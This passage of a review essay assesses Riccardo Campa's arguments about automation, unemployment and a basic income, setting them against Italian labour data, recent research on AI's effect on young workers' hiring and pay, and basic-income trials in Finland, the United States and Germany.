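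Italian workers also coped fairly well with competition from Chinese imports. Citino and Linarello (2019), in *The impact of Chinese import competition on Italian manufacturing*, followed workers in exposed industries between 1991 and 2007. These workers were less likely to keep their original jobs, but they moved to other firms, mostly in services and often outside their home area. Their careers were no more interrupted than other workers', and they did not lose pay. This is the reabsorption that Campa doubts, although it happened mainly before the crisis, when other firms were hiring.

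Chinese competition, however, accounts for only about a fifth of the 630,000 manufacturing jobs that Italy lost over that period. Other causes, which may well include automation, account for the remaining 500,000 or so. By one estimate, each robot in Germany replaced about two manufacturing workers between 1994 and 2014, or 275,000 in all. At that rate, Italy's 50,000 robots would have replaced about 100,000 workers, roughly 5 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1981 and 2011. The true Italian figure could be much higher or lower, and the calculation leaves out computers and the other machinery that Campa counts as automation.

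The local studies compare areas with one another, so they can miss an effect that reaches every area equally, such as a nationwide fall in demand. The usual measure also treats everyone in an industry as equally exposed to robots, including both welders and accountants, so Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2021) matched robots with occupations according to the tasks each performs. An effect may also exist even when the estimate is not statistically significant. Campa's claim that automation contributed to the decline of factory work remains plausible, but the evidence gives little support to his claim that it raised Italian unemployment.

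### Labour policy and the forecast for 2020

In this chapter, Campa attacks Italian governments' attempts since the early 1990s to create jobs by making workers cheaper and easier to dismiss. He argues that such measures cannot work because highly automated firms employ so few people that they worry more about energy prices than wages, while low-technology firms will always find cheaper labour abroad. This may be true of many factories, but the argument doesn't account for services. A restaurant in Rome can't move to a poorer country, and it employs a lot of people, so labour costs could greatly affect its hiring.

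Campa also borrows Gallino's objections to copying the United States. Gallino thought official figures overstated American employment by counting students who had worked for a single hour in the week of the survey. This objection is weak because European labour surveys follow the same one-hour rule. Gallino's welfare figures are more useful. In the late 1990s Denmark spent 32.7 per cent of its national product on welfare and had the lowest unemployment in Europe, while Spain spent less than Italy's 25.1 per cent and had an unemployment rate above 22 per cent. These figures show that generous welfare is compatible with low unemployment, though they cover too few countries to prove that welfare creates jobs.

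Campa also criticises a forecast that the Italian labour ministry made in February 2011. The ministry expected the labour force, meaning people with a job or looking for one, to shrink from 24.97 million in 2010 to between 23.0 and 23.6 million in 2020. It expected employment to reach between 23.3 and 24.9 million. Combining opposite ends of these ranges gives anything from a surplus of 0.3 million workers to a shortage of 1.9 million. The ministry nevertheless estimated that Italy would need 100,000 immigrants a year up to 2015 and 260,000 a year after that, or 1.8 million in all.

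Campa objected that the ministry had ignored both the crisis and automation, and he asked what the immigrants would do if robots replaced nurses and bricklayers. But he overstated the number of immigrant workers. He reached six million by adding the 1.8 million to the four million foreigners already living in Italy, who included children and other people who did not work.

The predicted labour shortage did not arrive. In 2020 Italy still had a labour force of about 25 million, and employment was between 22 and 23 million, below even the ministry's lower forecast. The pandemic explains part of this, but about two and a half million Italians were already looking for work in 2019. Campa was right to distrust the forecast, though automation was probably not the main reason it failed. Judged against its lower forecast for jobs, the ministry's largest error was underestimating how many people would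 want to work. Later retirement probably kept many of them in the labour force. Campa had himself called it "schizophrenic" to recruit workers abroad while making older Italians stay in their jobs longer.

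## Educated workers, four scenarios and a basic income

In chapter 2, Campa turns from factory workers to graduates. He argues against a 2013 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. The report covered a dozen technologies that its analysts expected to transform the economy by 2025. One was the automation of knowledge work, meaning work that relies on analysis, judgement and problem solving. The analysts accepted that some people would lose their jobs to machines, and they recommended more education, especially in mathematics, science and engineering.

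### McKinsey's forecast for 2025

The analysts expected computers to add as much output by 2025 as 75 to 90 million full-time knowledge workers in rich countries and 35 to 50 million in developing ones. At the yearly wages they assumed, $60,000 and $25,000 respectively, that work would be worth about $5.4 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year. Readers can infer little about lay-offs from this forecast of output, because the same staff might produce more.

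Campa's first main reply is that education cannot protect people from software that does what graduates do. He relies here on the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in June 2013 that educated workers were now as likely as others to be "displaced and devalued". His second is that companies that stop paying wages will lose customers, because workers are also consumers.

Campa is a little unfair to McKinsey. He says the analysts believed that jobs building machines would replace every job lost. But in a passage he quotes, they expect robots mainly to "redefine or eliminate jobs", and they call education only part of the solution. He also reads too much into Krugman's call for a safety net with health care and a minimum income. Campa takes this to mean paying all citizens simply for being citizens, but a government can also guarantee a minimum by topping up low incomes.

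### What AI can do and what has happened to jobs

Campa was right about the software. According to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a standard software engineering test, in 2023 and 71.7 per cent a year later. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. That month Anthropic also published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. AI can now do much of the work that McKinsey's analysts wanted to train people for.

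Brynjolfsson and colleagues use American payroll records to study whether people have lost jobs. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data up to June, they find no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

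Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Something else that hurt young graduates may therefore explain some of the gap.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but the comparisons still showed no significant increase. Unemployment could stay down even if fewer graduates got programming jobs, because they may take other jobs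 instead, though some of their training would be wasted.

French evidence also suggests that AI is affecting hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

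The evidence on pay conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find an adjustment in jobs but not in base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) find a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. If they are right, this looks like the technological impoverishment that Campa describes. But they find the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among top earners, which doesn't fit his warning about the educated middle class. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use seem the better guide to pay because they follow individuals month by month, though base pay leaves out bonuses.

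Neither side of the 2013 dispute was quite right. Graduates with technical degrees can no longer count on finding work easily. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent out about 450 applications without an offer, though economists were unsure how much AI was to blame for such cases. But the mass unemployment Campa feared had not arrived by mid-2026. It could yet come, since employers may still be adjusting to software that improved very quickly.

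### Expertise and experience

Neither Campa nor McKinsey's analysts expected experience to matter so much. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson suggest a possible reason. They ask whether a machine takes over the expert or the simple part of a job. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with harder problems that fewer people could solve. Over about four decades, their wages rose by 39 per cent and their employment fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the difficult tracking and pricing, so more people could do the remaining work. Their wages fell by 13 per cent and their employment rose by 175 per cent.

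AI that writes routine code can therefore give a senior engineer more time for design while replacing the skill a junior is paid for. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall and say that junior employment may grow as the work becomes easier to enter. But American payroll data so far show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI and little change in base pay. Pay may be slow to adjust, or employers may need fewer juniors, which is closer to Campa's view.

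Autor and Thompson also point out that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere. They expect apprenticeships, simulators and similar training to replace the lost entry-level jobs, which would give education a larger role than Campa allows.

### Four futures

In Chapter 4, Campa assumes that Krugman is right and considers what could follow. He describes each possible future by whether technology grows or declines, whether the economic and political system changes, whether governments plan technological development, and whether the market or society distributes wealth. He counts the system as changed only if the state owns the central bank and all citizens own the robotised industries.

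| Scenario | Technology | System | Development | Distribution of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned end of work | Growth | Unchanged | Spontaneous | Market |
| Planned end of robots | Degrowth | Changed | Planned | Social |
| Unplanned end of robots | Degrowth | Unchanged | Spontaneous | Market or social |
| Planned end of work | Growth | Changed | Planned | Social |

These conditions allow sixteen combinations, and Campa examines only a few. He leaves out, for example, growth in an unchanged system with social distribution, which is roughly the basic income under capitalism that he proposes in chapter 2.

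Campa follows the roboticist Moravec in describing the unplanned end of work. Today a factory worker pays a barber, who spends the money on food and shoes that other workers have produced. If robots take the factory jobs, the barber loses customers, because robots earn no wages and don't need haircuts. Money collects among the factories' owners, and prices fall because production is cheap and buyers are poor. In Moravec's most extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. Shorter hours can't prevent this forever, because the working day would eventually have to shrink to almost nothing.

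Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, reject the general claim that an economy needs workers' spending. Owners can buy things for themselves, or companies can make machines for other companies and build server farms on land that used to grow food. This argument is convincing, but it means that an economy could thrive while people without capital starved. It also weakens Campa's claim in chapter 2 that capitalists would lose their customers without a basic income.

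Campa's political argument, that voters who lose their livelihoods may overturn the system, still holds. So does his moral argument. Science and technology are the work of many people over centuries, often at public expense, and he thinks it unfair to tax workers for research that ends up displacing them.

### Why Campa rejects a ban

A country that banned AI would produce more expensive and worse goods than its competitors, so its companies would fail and unemployment would rise. If it closed its borders to protect them, smugglers would bring in foreign technology, and better-armed neighbours could threaten it. A worldwide ban would fail if a few countries refused to join. Even a world government that imposed a ban would have to destroy books, data and scientific knowledge, and clever children might rediscover the knowledge.

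This is a good case against abolishing AI altogether. It applies much less to narrower rules, such as requiring a human judge in court, which would not make a country's exports more expensive.

Campa thinks robots could also disappear by accident. Austerity might ruin a country's industry, as he believes it was already doing in Italy, or a government might tax its robotised companies out of business.

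### Taxes or shares

To avoid that second danger, Campa turns to a plan that Moravec credits to James Albus, an American engineer who led automation research at the National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s Albus suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the income, and anyone who squandered their shares could work for others. Incomes would depend on how well the companies performed, and voters could not simply raise them at the next election.

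Yet in chapter 2 Campa recommends a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen without conditions, and calls it probably the only remedy that would save capitalism from a possible collapse. He mentions Albus's plan there as a more radical alternative and doesn't repeat the warning about taxes. Even chapter 4 is inconsistent, because its conclusion accepts both taxation and shared ownership as forms of the planned end of work, although the scenario's conditions require shared ownership. The passage from Moravec that Campa quotes in support also begins with Albus's shares and ends with corporate taxes, which would pay for pensions as the retirement age fell "towards birth".

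The two methods differ less than the warning suggests. A 40 per cent tax on a profit of €100 million raises €40 million. Citizens who own 40 per cent of the company's shares receive the same amount if it pays out all its profit. A company that makes no profit pays no profits tax, so the tax is unlikely to bankrupt a company directly, though it can discourage investment or drive firms abroad. Shared ownership has a similar difficulty at the start, because buying the shares costs public money and seizing them would frighten investors.

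Ownership may still be more secure politically than a basic income. Autor and Thompson prefer it because a tax-funded payment needs continuing support from voters, whereas owners have a claim of their own. They add conditions that Albus's plan, as Campa reports it, lacks. The stakes must be large, give owners a say in how companies are run, and be hard for rich buyers to acquire quickly. If governments gave stakes only to newborns and the young, ownership would take decades to spread.

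Companies might also move abroad to escape either method. Campa replies that nations may have to leave the world market for a while, and that a technologically advanced one could do so if it had enough energy and scientific talent. But few countries make all their own chips and machines, so most that left would suffer some of the weakness he predicts for countries that ban AI.

### What a basic income would cost

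Campa presents Finland as the country furthest ahead, with a planned payment of €560 a month, but he gives no costing. Finland had about 4.4 million adults in 2017:

4.4 million × €560 × 12 months ≈ €29.6 billion a year

That was about 13 per cent of the country's national product and more than half of the central government's budget. The net cost would be lower, because the payment would replace some benefits and the state could tax part of it back from better-off people. But €560 was roughly what an unemployed Finn on the basic benefit already received after tax. It would not let many people live without a job, and doubling it would double the gross cost. In the United States, Korinek and Juelfs estimate that $1,000 a month for everyone would use up almost all federal revenue.

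Finland held its trial in 2017 and 2018. Kela, the social insurance institution, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58 €560 a month, whether or not they found work. In the first year they worked about as much as unemployed people outside the trial. Between November 2017 and October 2018 they worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group, but stricter rules for ordinary benefits took effect during that period, so the difference is hard to interpret. Recipients also reported less stress and greater satisfaction with life, though many people did not answer the survey.

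Campa wrote that Finland would extend the payment to all citizens if the trial worked. The government let the trial end instead. Swiss voters had rejected a basic income by 77 per cent to 23 in June 2016, before his article appeared. In Italy the Five Star Movement introduced a "citizen's income" in 2019, but only for poor households, and recipients who could work had to look for jobs. Giorgia Meloni's government replaced it with narrower benefits by 2024.

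Newer trials suggest that modest payments don't make most people stop working. In an American study by the non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. In Germany, 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years did not reduce their hours compared with people who received nothing.

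These results support Campa's expectation that recipients would go on working, at least while jobs exist. They cannot test the rest of his plan. The payments were temporary, so recipients had good reason to keep their jobs, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund a basic income for a whole country.

### Who would stop working first?

Korinek and Juelfs work out how a society should phase out work if machines become cheap enough. In their model, a person with enough other income to survive should work only if the wage is above

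w̄ = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

Here T is income from sources other than work and c₀ is the cost of survival. The numerator is the value of the first bit of free time a person gives up, and the denominator is the value of a little extra spending money. If an hour of free time is worth 12 units and an extra euro is worth 1 unit, the person should work only for more than €12 an hour. If a larger basic income reduces the value of an extra euro to 0.6 units, the threshold rises to €20.

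Korinek and Juelfs argue that people who produce little and dislike their jobs should stop working first, because society loses least when they do. Campa, by contrast, expects everyone's hours to be cut gradually on the way to the planned end of work. Korinek and Juelfs also support his hope that a basic income would strengthen employees against employers, because labour becomes scarcer and wages rise when some people work less.

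In the simplest version of Korinek and Juelfs's ideal allocation, everyone consumes the same amount while the most productive people do the remaining work. Those people may ask why they should work, a problem that Campa sees and the allocation sets aside. He suggests paying such "irreplaceable" workers a salary on top of the citizen's wage, or requiring everybody to do a few hours of civil or military service. Korinek and Juelfs would generally leave people free to choose whether to work, but they accept that governments might encourage work if it brings social benefits such as companionship or political stability.

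They think benefits aimed at the poor currently do more good than a basic income, but they would start a small basic income now and let it grow with non-labour income. This seems more sensible than introducing a full basic income before the jobs have gone, and it would cost little if Campa's forecast proved wrong.

### Medieval working years

Campa argues that the planned end of work isn't utopian, because people worked much less before the industrial revolution. He quotes the sociologist Juliet Schor, who puts the working year at 150 days for thirteenth-century peasant families, 175 for servile labourers in the fourteenth century and 180 for later farmer-miners. A modern employee with five weeks' holiday and ten public holidays works about 225 days.

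The first figure counts only the days families spent on their own land, which leaves out work for a lord or for wages, and probably much spinning, cooking and care of animals. It comes from an early estimate by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who now thinks people worked closer to 300 days. Other historians still think the working year was short. In 2019 Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared yearly with daily wages and concluded that earlier researchers had overestimated how many days medieval labourers worked.

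Campa's point doesn't really depend on the Middle Ages. He also claims that people now work more than in the twentieth century, but a 2004 essay he cites, written by the sociologist James Hughes for the IEET, reports that yearly hours in most industrial countries fell from about 3,000 around 1900 to between 1,500 and 1,900 around 2000. That fall is better evidence that technology can bring more leisure, and it happened without an end to paid work.

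### Care and live performance

Campa expects people to pay for human company even in a highly automated society. Audiences buy concert tickets although a recording may sound better, because they admire the drummer's skill and want to see the band. Lonely or depressed patients need a relationship with another person, so he predicts more demand for social workers. He wants schools to teach more art, philosophy and social understanding, along with enough science for citizens to understand the machines that support them.

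Hughes, who also wants a basic income, doubts that people will go on preferring humans. He points to the success of highly automated fast-food chains. But those restaurants still employ many people, and customers' preference for speed in fast food may not extend to nursing.

Korinek and Juelfs give a more useful test. What they call "nostalgic jobs" survive if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when machines do the work better, and can afford to pay for human work. Concerts easily meet the first two conditions, and a basic income would help with the third. But one band can entertain thousands of people, so live music is unlikely to employ many of the workers displaced by machines.

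Care could employ far more people, but Campa's case for it is weaker. He accepts robot companions for dementia patients in chapter 3, and in chapter 4 he imagines families enjoying their free time while robots look after people. Some patients will surely insist on a human carer, but others may prefer a machine that is available all night and doesn't lose patience to an overworked stranger, especially when they need help with washing or medicine more than conversation.
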